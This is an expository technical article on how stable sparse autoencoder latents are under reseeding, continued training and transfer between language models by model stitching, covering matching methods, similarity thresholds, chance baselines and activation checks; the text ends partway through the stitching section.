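# How stable sparse autoencoder features are under retraining and model stitching

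## Sparse autoencoders and what it means for a feature to stay the same

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can interpret. Each part is a *latent*, a unit that is zero on most inputs and active on a few. Researchers look at the inputs that activate a latent and give it a description, such as "Arabic script" or "DNA sequences". They may then use the latent to check whether a concept is present inside the model, or to steer the model's behaviour.

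All of this assumes that the latent is fairly durable. The Arabic-script latent may not persist if someone trains the SAE for longer, adapts it to a bigger model, or trains a new one from a different random start. Whether it does depends on which of these they do and on what counts as the same latent.

### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, called *activations*, which its layers revise one after another. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly every current language model, each layer adds its output to a running total called the *residual stream*. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that many SAE experiments still use, the residual stream holds 768 numbers per token.

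Individual neurons are usually hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential SAE paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper explains this by *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. This works tolerably well as long as few features are present at once. An SAE tries to separate these features, so it normally has many more latents than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activations of 512 neurons using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

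In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, lightly adapted, an SAE takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The vector $f(x)$ has one entry per latent, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of the entries to zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of latent $i$; together with the bias, it determines when the latent fires. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the vector $d_i$, is what the latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ when it does fire. Training minimises

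$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)),$$

where the squared error rewards a faithful reconstruction, $S$ penalises having many latents active, and $\lambda$ sets the price of one against the other.

The length of $d_i$ means little, because in a ReLU SAE, doubling it and halving the same latent's encoder weights and bias leaves the output unchanged. Researchers therefore scale each decoder vector to length one, and the result is the latent's *feature direction*. The word *feature* alone is best kept for the property of the input (such as being in Arabic script) that someone takes the latent to represent. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which is unfortunate here because whether a latent tracks one settled property is part of the dispute.

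Four ways of enforcing sparsity recur in the experiments. ReLU with an L1 penalty zeroes negative values and penalises the sum of the positive ones, which also shrinks all activations. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values for each token and zeroes the rest, with no penalty term. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) took it from earlier work and scaled it up. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), keeps an average of $k$ values per token across a batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the selection across the batch. JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own learned threshold, outputs zero below it, and penalises the number of active latents.

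### Dead latents and explained variance

Some latents stop firing. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures. To reduce this, they initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added an auxiliary loss that uses dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents.

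Papers use very different cut-offs for calling a latent dead. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, flag a latent as dead during training once it has been silent for more than 20 batches of 8,192 tokens, or about 164,000 tokens. That rule would count a latent that fires once in a million tokens as dead most of the time, while the rule of Gao and colleagues would count it as alive. The definition also depends on the activation function. With ReLU, a latent is alive if its input rises above zero on at least one token. With TopK, the input must also be among the $k$ largest on that token, a stricter condition that *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) works out formally.

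Dead latents can inflate measures of stability. A latent that never fires receives no gradient from the reconstruction error, so its decoder direction stays fixed unless an auxiliary loss changes it, and a naive measure counts it as perfectly stable. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed dead latents from their plot of how far directions turn during training, to keep the region near perfect similarity readable.

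The standard measure of how well an SAE reconstructs is *explained variance*:

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x}\rVert^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the average activation. An SAE that always outputs the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Some papers report one minus this figure, the fraction of unexplained variance. For scale, a TopK SAE that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2, with 64 of its 16,384 latents active on each token, reaches 0.892. The formula does not refer to any particular latent. Two SAEs can tie on explained variance while having quite different sets of directions, so a good score is no evidence that the latents are the ones another run would have found.

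### The hope of "true features"

A 2023 conjecture by Bricken and colleagues gave a fairly specific reason to expect the same latents when an SAE is retrained. They proposed that there is an idealised set of features, which they called "true features", that the method would return if the SAE could be arbitrarily large. They said they were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description.

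They also tested whether latents recur across models. They trained two one-layer transformers that differed in random seed, trained an SAE on each, and matched every latent in one SAE to the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it best. The median correlation was 0.72, against 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons the same way. They read this as evidence that the latents are not mere artefacts of the method, or are at least consistent artefacts. That concession is important because a consistent quirk of SAE training would also produce latents that recur.

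Leask and colleagues later said that the hope would require a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further, which they call *canonical*. Their experiments are evidence against the last two properties. Smaller SAEs miss information that larger ones capture, and a latent for "Einstein" in a large SAE decomposes into pieces such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

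If a model had one correct list of features and SAEs found it, training an SAE twice should produce the same list. In practice, SAEs that differ only in their random seed share some latents and not others. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across seeds among the known failure modes of SAEs, along with dead latents. This instability counts against the strong form of the conjecture. How much it counts against any single latent depends on exactly what failed to reappear.

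### Direction, firing and effect

A latent has a decoder direction, a set of inputs on which it fires, and an effect on the model's output when it fires. Any of these can change while another stays the same, because they depend on different parts of the autoencoder and the model. The decoder sets the direction. The encoder and its bias determine which inputs the latent fires on. Under TopK, firing also depends on the other latents, since a latent can drop out of the $k$ largest when another's activation increases. The effect on the output depends on the direction and on how later layers use it.

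A latent can change which tokens it fires on while its decoder direction stays the same. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. That share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5. If the latent's encoder bias were lowered by 5 and everything else, including the decoder direction, stayed the same, the latent would fire only where its activation used to exceed 5. It would stop firing on many tokens, and Arabic script would make up 98% of those that remained.

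In the reverse case, the decoder vector is rotated by 60 degrees and the encoder is unchanged. A ReLU latent would then fire on exactly the same tokens, at the same strength, but the cosine similarity between its old and new decoder directions would be only 0.5. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular.

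Latents that fire on the same tokens can also appear to have different effects. Bricken and colleagues found a pair of latents, one from each of their two transformers, that both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations like "@pone.0082392". Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their *logit weights*, which approximate how much a latent raises or lowers each possible next token, correlate negatively. Only one token had a high weight in both models, the full stop that does come next. All the other weights were interference, small values on tokens that were implausible anyway. When the researchers weighted each latent's activations by its effect on the token that actually followed, similarity in effect agreed well with similarity in firing across the two SAEs. So the "pone" latents plausibly do the same job, and correlating their logit weights was too crude a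 way to compare their effects.

In ordinary SAEs, latents with similar decoder directions tend to have similar activations. Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 and found that, for pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, similarity of direction predicted similarity of activation well (R² = 0.87). This is a decent reason to use the decoder direction, which takes little compute to compare, as a stand-in for the rest of the feature. The reason is weaker when the decoder is retrained separately from the encoder, because this changes the process that normally aligns the two.

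### What happens to a latent's index

Each latent has an index, which is its position in the SAE's weight matrices. Whether an index still identifies the same latent after a change to the SAE depends on the kind of change.

*Continued training* starts from an existing SAE's weights. Latent 3450 is normally still the same latent afterward, so one can measure directly how far its direction has turned. However, some recipes, including that of Bricken and colleagues, periodically take latents that have stopped activating and reset their encoder weights to match data that the SAE reconstructs badly. A reset latent keeps its index but is in effect a new latent.

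*Transfer* carries the SAE into another model. Chen and colleagues first learn a *model stitch*, in this case a pair of affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that translate one model's residual stream into the other's and back. They then apply these maps to the SAE's weights to get a *transferred SAE* that runs on the second model. Each latent keeps its index $i$, but its direction now lies in a different space. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m, the smaller model in one of their pairs, and 768 in Pythia-160m, so the cosine between a latent's old and new directions is undefined. Comparing them requires translating the old direction first, so any comparison inherits the errors of the translation. If training then continues in the second model, the index still identifies the latent, and the translated direction is the starting point.

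Leask and colleagues use the name "SAE stitching" for a different method, which is better called *latent swapping*. They take two SAEs of different sizes that were trained on the same model and move latents from the larger into the smaller. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, and the latent should replace its counterpart there. Unlike stitching two models together, latent swapping needs no map, because both SAEs write into the same space.

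*Reseeding* trains a new SAE on the same activations from a different random start. Gerasimov and colleagues did this 96 times in their main experiment, feeding every run the same activations in the same order, so that only the initial weights differed. (The comparison by Bricken and colleagues was looser, since the underlying transformers differed too.) Here the index is lost, and the reason is elementary. The reconstruction is a sum over latents, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Formally, let $\Pi$ be a matrix that shuffles the latents. Replace $W_{\text{enc}}$ by $\Pi W_{\text{enc}}$, $b_{\text{enc}}$ by $\Pi b_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ by $W_{\text{dec}}\Pi^{\top}$. The latent activations become $\Pi f(x)$, and the reconstruction is

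$$W_{\text{dec}}\,\Pi^{\top}\Pi\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}},$$

exactly as before. The sparsity penalty is a sum or a count over latents, so it does not change either (with JumpReLU, each threshold moves along with its latent). An SAE with 16,384 latents therefore has 16,384 factorial equivalent orderings, a number of roughly 62,000 digits, and unless the training objective itself imposes an order, the random start settles which of them a run ends up in.

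Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script at index 3450 in one SAE and at index 1334 in the other. Comparing the latents at index 3450 in both SAEs would have paired the Arabic script feature with an unrelated one, suggesting that it had not survived. Comparing SAEs from separate runs therefore requires first working out which latents correspond, if any do.

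## Comparing feature directions before and after

To compare two SAEs, researchers discard the dead latents, scale the decoder vectors to length one, pair the latents, score the pairs, work out what unrelated directions would have scored, and check that paired latents also fire on the same inputs. They differ most in how they pair latents and what they count as a match, and the result can depend heavily on both. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs from three random seeds on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with some latent in another run. The share fell below 2% when the encoder directions also had to match.

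### Preparing the two SAEs

Dead latents inflate the stability score during continued training but lower it when comparing SAEs trained from different seeds. Each dead latent still points roughly where it was randomly initialized, so it matches nothing in the other SAE. When two SAEs share a seed, their dead latents can match simply because they started in the same place. A shared seed is a concern for live latents too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed. They suspect that an earlier finding of good matches between SAEs on adjacent layers depends on this shared seed.

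Jedryszek and Crook call a latent alive if the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions exceeds 0.1, a test that uses only the weights rather than how often the latent fires. Any filter that excludes dead latents changes the denominator of later percentages. When they added an L2 penalty on the weights in the MNIST experiment, strictly matching latents made up 12.5% of all latents but 22.5% of the living ones. The same kind of penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive in a language-model SAE, so a percentage of them is hard to interpret without the number of living latents.

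Latents that almost never fire need a separate filter. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* describes a cluster of ultra-rare latents that nearly all had the same encoder direction, though their decoder directions differed. On one input, 95% of them fired together. The same encoder direction appeared with other random seeds. Anyone comparing encoder directions across those runs would find a very close match for nearly every latent in the cluster and might report thousands of reproducible features, even though only one direction had recurred.

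Scaling decoder vectors to length one is simple but easy to forget, because some training code does not do it. The comparison set needs scaling too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) normalises every SAE decoder and every artificial control before computing anything, so that differences reflect direction and not length.

### Choosing the pairing

If $d_i$ is the unit-length decoder direction of latent $i$ in SAE A and $d'_j$ is that of latent $j$ in SAE B, their cosine similarity is the dot product $d_i \cdot d'_j$.

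The *same-index cosine* is $d_i \cdot d'_i$. It suits continued training, and transferred SAEs whose starting directions have been translated, because the index still identifies the latent in both cases. A quick way to catch latents that the training recipe has reset is to check that each new latent is still closer to the old latent with the same index than to any other old latent.

The *best-match cosine* of latent $i$ is

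$$b_i = \max_j \; d_i \cdot d'_j .$$

It needs no shared indexing, it works between SAEs of different sizes, and it gives each latent its own score. Gerasimov and colleagues build their *reappearance probability* on it. They take one SAE as the anchor, train $N$ others from different seeds, and compute for each anchor latent

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \; d_i \cdot d^{(k)}_j \ge \theta\right],$$

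which is the share of the other SAEs that contain at least one direction within the threshold $\theta$. Averaging $b_i$ over all latents gives a score for the whole SAE, which many papers call mean maximum cosine similarity.

Best-match scores depend on which SAE is the starting point. A high average from SAE A to SAE B means that latents in A generally have close matches in B, but B may also contain many latents that A lacks. Starting from the old SAE shows which of its latents survived retraining, and starting from the new one shows which latents are new. Jedryszek and Crook average the scores from both starting points into a single number, which hides any difference between them.

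*One-to-one matching* forbids two latents from sharing a counterpart. Among all permutations $\pi$ of the latents, it selects the one that maximises

$$\sum_i d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} .$$

The Hungarian algorithm is guaranteed to find the one-to-one matching between two dictionaries' features that has the highest total similarity. It is the right choice for claims about a dictionary as a whole, such as "two runs learned the same set of features", because it prevents five features in one dictionary from all matching the same feature in the other.

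Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a standard score of this kind, the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC). For two SAEs with $M$ latents each, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{M} \left| d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} \right| .$$

It equals 1 when the two decoders' vectors are the same except for their order, length and sign. Despite the name, it does not measure correlation over data. The term comes from independent component analysis, an older family of methods for separating mixed signals.

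EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported in an earlier write-up of their experiments that exact matching took at least eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory for SAEs with 131,000 latents, with running time growing as the cube of the number of latents. The simpler method usually gives almost the same answer. Paulo and Belrose found that most latents in a pair of 32,768-latent SAEs got the same score with either method. The exceptions were latents whose nearest neighbour already had a partner. When Gerasimov and colleagues swapped one method for the other, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8% (intersection divided by union).

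The two methods should give different results when a dictionary contains duplicated latents. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trained several kinds of dictionary on DINOv2, an image model. One of them, MP-SAE, had about 352 duplicated directions. Its mean correlation coefficient across seeds was 0.69, while its score on a second consistency measure was 0.87. For a TopK SAE with about three duplicates, the same two scores were 0.88 and 0.90. The duplicates are a plausible cause of the larger gap between MP-SAE's scores, though these figures alone do not prove it.

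Surplus latents also lower PW-MCC. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. The SAEs scored 0.95 when matched against the true features but only 0.77 when matched against each other. The first score uses only the 80 best-fitting latents, while the second covers all 160, including surplus latents that differed between runs. Two SAEs can therefore have a middling PW-MCC even when each has recovered nearly all the true features.

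All of these measures use decoders only. Paulo and Belrose add the encoders by running the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder directions. They count a latent as *shared* only if both runs give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. This *encoder–decoder agreement* helps guard against accidental matches. Latents with the same partner in both matchings had an average similarity of 0.72, against 0.33 for latents with two different partners. In Paulo and Belrose's language-model SAEs, the extra condition excluded few latents that had already passed the threshold. In Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST experiment, it excluded nearly all of them, so decoder agreement does not guarantee encoder agreement.

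### Three latents, three different answers

A small example shows how the pairing can change the verdict. Let the activation space have three dimensions, and let the latents of SAE B point along its three perpendicular axes. In SAE A, $a_3$ coincides with $b_3$. The other two latents both lie close to $b_1$. One of them, $a_1$, leans 16 degrees from $b_1$ towards $b_2$, and $a_2$ leans 20 degrees the opposite way. The cosines are:

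| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0.94 | −0.34 | 0 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Starting from A, the best matches score 0.96, 0.94 and 1, for an average of 0.97, and all three latents pass a threshold of 0.7. Starting from B, they score 0.96, 0.28 and 1, so the average drops to 0.75 and $b_2$ has no counterpart.

One-to-one matching pairs $a_3$ with $b_3$, which leaves two options. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives a total of 0.96 − 0.34 = 0.62. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 0.28 + 0.94 = 1.22, so the algorithm takes this option. The average over all three pairs is 0.74, a fair summary of two SAEs that approximately share two directions.

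One-to-one matching represents $a_1$ much less fairly. The latents $a_1$ and $b_1$ have a cosine of 0.96 and are each other's nearest neighbours, yet the matching assigns $a_1$ to $b_2$, and a table of results would list $a_1$ as lost. The algorithm maximises the total cosine across all pairs, so it will break up a good pair if improving a worse one raises the total. For a question about one particular latent, its best-match cosine is safer to use.

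### How close is close enough

Most of these papers count two latents as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. In their latent-swapping experiments, Leask and colleagues added latents from a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents to one with 768. Adding latents whose best match was below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction, while adding those above it tended to make it worse. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, Leask and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4. EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excluded more than 99% of the latents whose encoder and decoder matchings disagreed. These are sensible reasons for using 0.7 on the SAEs in question, but they don't show that it marks the point where two latents mean the same thing.

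A cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 is lenient because it allows matched vectors to be about 46 degrees apart, and at that angle only 49% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. If two directions each match a third at angle $\varphi$, they can be up to $2\varphi$ apart, so the cosine between them can be as low as $\cos 2\varphi = 2\cos^2\varphi - 1$.

| Threshold | Largest angle | Squared length along the match | Lowest cosine between two matches of one direction |
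|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 66° | 16% | −0.68 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 64% | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 90% | 0.81 |

With a cosine threshold of 0.7, two directions that both match a third can be orthogonal to each other. More ordinarily, if both have cosine 0.7 with the third and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is not a match. A latent that reappears in 95 of 95 runs therefore has a direction within 46 degrees of it in every run, but there may be no single direction common to all 95.

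There is some evidence that latents with similar directions tend to get similar descriptions. Song and colleagues paired the latents of two SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, generated an explanation of each latent automatically, and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. But the top bin runs from 0.58 to 1 and contains 13,640 of the roughly 16,400 pairs, and each average comes from 20 pairs, so we cannot use these averages to place the boundary at 0.7 or anywhere else within that bin.

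How much the threshold matters depends on the distribution of scores. Paulo and Belrose found a cluster of close matches and a cluster of poor ones, with relatively few latents between them, so a somewhat different threshold would change the count of matched latents only modestly. A process that shifts every latent by a similar amount could instead produce a single peak around 0.7, and then a small change in the threshold would reverse the conclusion.

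Publishing the whole distribution avoids the problem, and using several thresholds mostly avoids it. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, gives the share of matched pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Researchers can use a stricter threshold when the true features are known. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) counted an artificial feature as recovered only if its match reached 0.95. None of his 200 SAEs recovered the full set, and their median best-match cosines were between 0.5 and 0.7. In an SAE at the top of that range, half of the latents would have passed the usual threshold of 0.7.

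### Signed or absolute cosine

In the SAEs discussed here, a latent's activation cannot be negative, so two opposite directions, which have a cosine of −1, count as different features. A latent with direction $d$ can only push the reconstruction towards $d$, and pushing it the other way takes a second latent with direction $-d$. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example in which the activations are $a v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction and the number $a$ takes both signs. An SAE that aligns its latents with $v$ needs two of them, one writing $v$ when $a$ is positive and another writing $-v$ when it is negative. These two latents never fire on the same input, but a score based on absolute cosine would treat them as identical.

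Signed cosine is therefore the natural choice, and Gerasimov and colleagues use it. Song and colleagues, and Jedryszek and Crook, use the absolute value of the cosine. Song and colleagues have a good reason to do so with their artificial data, because the true features' strengths are Gaussian and are positive or negative equally often, so the sign of a true feature's direction is arbitrary. The case for absolute values is weaker for SAEs trained on a language model.

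Taking absolute values can also change which latents are paired. In the three-latent example, the cosine of −0.34 between $a_2$ and $b_2$ becomes 0.34. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ now totals 1.30, more than the previous pairing's 1.22, so the algorithm selects it instead. This is better for $a_1$, which is again matched with its nearest neighbour, but it counts $a_2$ and $b_2$ as similar even though they point in partly opposite directions.

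### What chance alone would score

A best-match cosine is the largest of thousands of cosines, so it is well above zero even when the two SAEs are unrelated. The *random-dictionary baseline* is the score that two unrelated sets of random directions would get.

Fix one unit vector in $d$ dimensions and draw a second at random. Their cosine averages zero, with variance $1/d$, and for large $d$ it is close to normally distributed. The probability that it exceeds some value $t$ is therefore roughly

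$$P(\cos > t) \approx e^{-d t^2/2}.$$

With $M$ random directions to choose from, the expected number above $t$ is $M e^{-d t^2/2}$. The best of them will lie near the value of $t$ at which this expected number is one. Setting $M e^{-d t^2/2} = 1$ and solving gives

$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{d}} .$$

For $M$ = 32,768 latents and $d$ = 768 dimensions, this is $\sqrt{20.8/768} \approx 0.16$. The approximation is slightly high, and a more careful calculation gives an average nearer 0.15. The baseline is marginally higher for absolute cosines because each random direction can match with either sign, so $2M$ replaces $M$ in the formula.

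The formula's result depends heavily on the number of dimensions but only slightly on the number of latents, which enters through a logarithm. For 131,072 latents in 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3 8B, it gives about 0.08. Chance similarity is much higher in small test cases. To compare SAE types, Song and colleagues used artificial data with 16 true features in 8 dimensions. TopK SAEs scored 0.97 against the true features and standard SAEs scored 0.63. The normal approximation is inaccurate in 8 dimensions, but the exact distribution puts the median best absolute cosine between one direction and 16 random ones at about 0.68. One-to-one matching would lower that somewhat, but 0.63 may still be little better than chance, and the advantage of TopK in this test is, if anything, larger than the two scores suggest.

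Each measure has its own chance baseline. Same-index cosine involves no search for the closest match, so it averages zero for unrelated directions. Jedryszek and Crook note that its average absolute value in 512 dimensions is 0.035. One-to-one matching scores lower than best-match on random directions because latents cannot share a partner. The share of latents above 0.7 is effectively zero by chance in any model with hundreds of dimensions. In GPT-2, a best-match cosine of 0.4 is far above chance but still too low to count as a match, and readers cannot distinguish it from 0.15 if a paper reports only the share above 0.7.

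Two papers from 2026 make this baseline a standard part of the measurement. Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, makes the argument above exact by deriving the baseline from the order statistics of dot products between random unit vectors. The predictions match the scores of random dictionaries to within 0.03% in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* computes a separate baseline for each measure and treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent. For example, nine SAEs give 36 pairs, but each SAE appears in eight of them, so one odd run affects eight results, and error bars that assume 36 independent measurements would be too narrow. Using its baselines, the paper reports cases where decoder similarity was within 1.5% of chance although the reconstruction looked converged.

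Liu reports scores as multiples of chance, which need care when comparing models with different baselines. For a small transformer with 128 dimensions, the average best-match cosine levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times random, which implies a baseline of 0.30. For Pythia-410m, with 1,024 dimensions, the scores reached 4.3 to 4.7 times random, but the baseline there is only about 0.1, so the cosine itself was probably near 0.5, lower than in the small transformer. The largest possible multiple is one divided by the baseline, which is 3.3 in the small transformer and about 10 in Pythia. Rescaling the score so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, as $(s - s_0)/(1 - s_0)$ for a score $s$ and baseline $s_0$, makes such comparisons fairer and gives the small transformer a score of 0.61.

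The random-dictionary baseline is also easy to beat. It assumes directions are spread evenly over the whole space, but a language model's activations are not. If the decoder directions of two SAEs all lay within the same 200 of 768 dimensions, the formula with $d$ = 200 would give 0.32 for $M$ = 32,768, so the SAEs could comfortably exceed the 0.16 baseline just by finding the same subspace, without sharing a single latent. The baseline is uninformative for continued training, because a latent that starts from its old position will beat it easily. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* uses a better comparison for that case. It retrains the SAE with the same recipe while keeping the model frozen, and measures how far the directions move.

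Resampling dead latents can produce a false rise in similarity that comparing against a random baseline would not reveal. Liu tracked the average best-match cosine across seeds during training. With resampling, it rose to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of runs without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to training dynamics, not to anything the SAEs had learned. Two runs on the same data often reconstruct the same inputs badly early on, so both probably reset their dead latents to nearly the same directions, and the latents drift apart again once training resumes. Measuring only at epoch 10 would have made reproducibility look excellent. Measuring well after the last resampling step, ideally at several checkpoints, avoids this error.

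### Checking the activations

Decoder cosine measures whether two latents have similar directions, not whether they fire on the same tokens. Bal (2026) argues in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* that SAE evaluations often confuse the two. The second check is to run both SAEs on the same held-out text and correlate the activations of each matched pair of latents. This takes one correlation per pair. Searching for each latent's best partner by activation would take one for every possible pair, which is more than a billion for two SAEs with 32,768 latents each.

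The best evidence that decoder cosine can stand in for this check is still the R² of 0.87 from Leask and colleagues. It comes from the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and covers only pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5. It therefore supports the inference that latents with a cosine of 0.9 fire more alike than latents with a cosine of 0.6, but not that latents with a cosine of 0.2 fire differently.

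Latents with nearly perpendicular decoder directions can still fire identically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves that two TopK SAEs can both reconstruct the activations $a v$ perfectly while every direction in one is nearly perpendicular to every direction in the other. The first SAE uses the pair of directions $\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u$ and $\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$, with $u$ perpendicular to $v$. When $a$ is positive, both latents fire equally, their $u$ parts cancel, and $v$ remains. (A mirrored pair handles negative $a$.) The second SAE does the same with another direction, $u'$, perpendicular to both $v$ and $u$. The cosine between a direction from the first SAE and one from the second is at most $\cos^2\theta$ in size, which approaches zero as $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees. But the latents for positive $a$ in both SAEs fire on the same inputs,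 in proportion to $a$, so their activations correlate perfectly. A trained SAE probably wouldn't look quite like this, but the construction shows that a low decoder cosine doesn't prove that a feature is missing from the other SAE.

Some SAE designs lower decoder cosines for purely geometric reasons. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs whose decoder vectors have only a few nonzero entries. If a vector has $s$ nonzero entries of equal size out of $d$, its cosine with a vector spread evenly over all $d$ entries is at most $\sqrt{s/d}$. For 64 entries out of 768, the limit is 0.29, so the two vectors could not pass a threshold of 0.7 even if they represented the same feature. The paper therefore also measures *Jaccard overlap*, the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does.

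Correlation gives most weight to strong activations, while Jaccard overlap ignores strength. If retraining raises the level at which a latent begins to fire, as with the Arabic-script latent, the correlation can stay fairly high because the strong activations remain, but the overlap falls because many weakly activating tokens drop out. Both measures need a lot of text for rare latents. A latent that fires once in a million tokens will fire only about ten times in a sample of 10 million, so its correlation will be mostly noise.

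High decoder similarity can also overstate agreement. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* found that longer training raised decoder agreement between seeds, while agreement in activations lagged behind. The encoder must detect its own feature without responding to others that overlap with it, so its direction can differ from the decoder's. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, the median cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions was only 0.5.

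## Carrying a sparse autoencoder into another model

An SAE trained on one model does not work on another, even if both have learned similar features, because each model arranges its activation space differently. Chen and colleagues therefore use their model stitch to translate an SAE from a smaller model to a larger one. They tried this on three pairs: Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma-2. The models in each pair share a tokenizer, so they split text into the same tokens. They aim to save compute by starting the larger model's SAE training from the translated weights. The translated SAE's performance before this training is also a rough test of how similar the two models' features are.

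### Fitting the two maps

Call the smaller model A and the larger one B, with residual streams of $d_A$ and $d_B$ dimensions. Chen and colleagues write activations as rows, so matrices multiply them from the right. (In this notation, a latent's encoder direction is a column of $W_e$ and its decoder direction is a row of $W_d$, the reverse of the convention used so far.) The stitch consists of one map up and one map down:

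$$T_\uparrow(h_A) = h_A P_\uparrow + b_\uparrow, \qquad T_\downarrow(h_B) = h_B P_\downarrow + b_\downarrow .$$

Both models process the same text, and for each token the training compares the translated activation with the one the other model actually produced. The loss has four terms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} = {} & \text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(h_A),\, h_B\big) + \text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(h_B),\, h_A\big) \\
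& + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)),\, h_A\big) + \alpha\,\text{MSE}\big(T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)),\, h_B\big),
\end{aligned}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms penalise bad translations. The last two are an *inversion penalty* on round trips that fail to return to their starting point. Chen and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and settled on 1. The final term normally cannot reach zero, because a round trip from B passes through A's smaller space.

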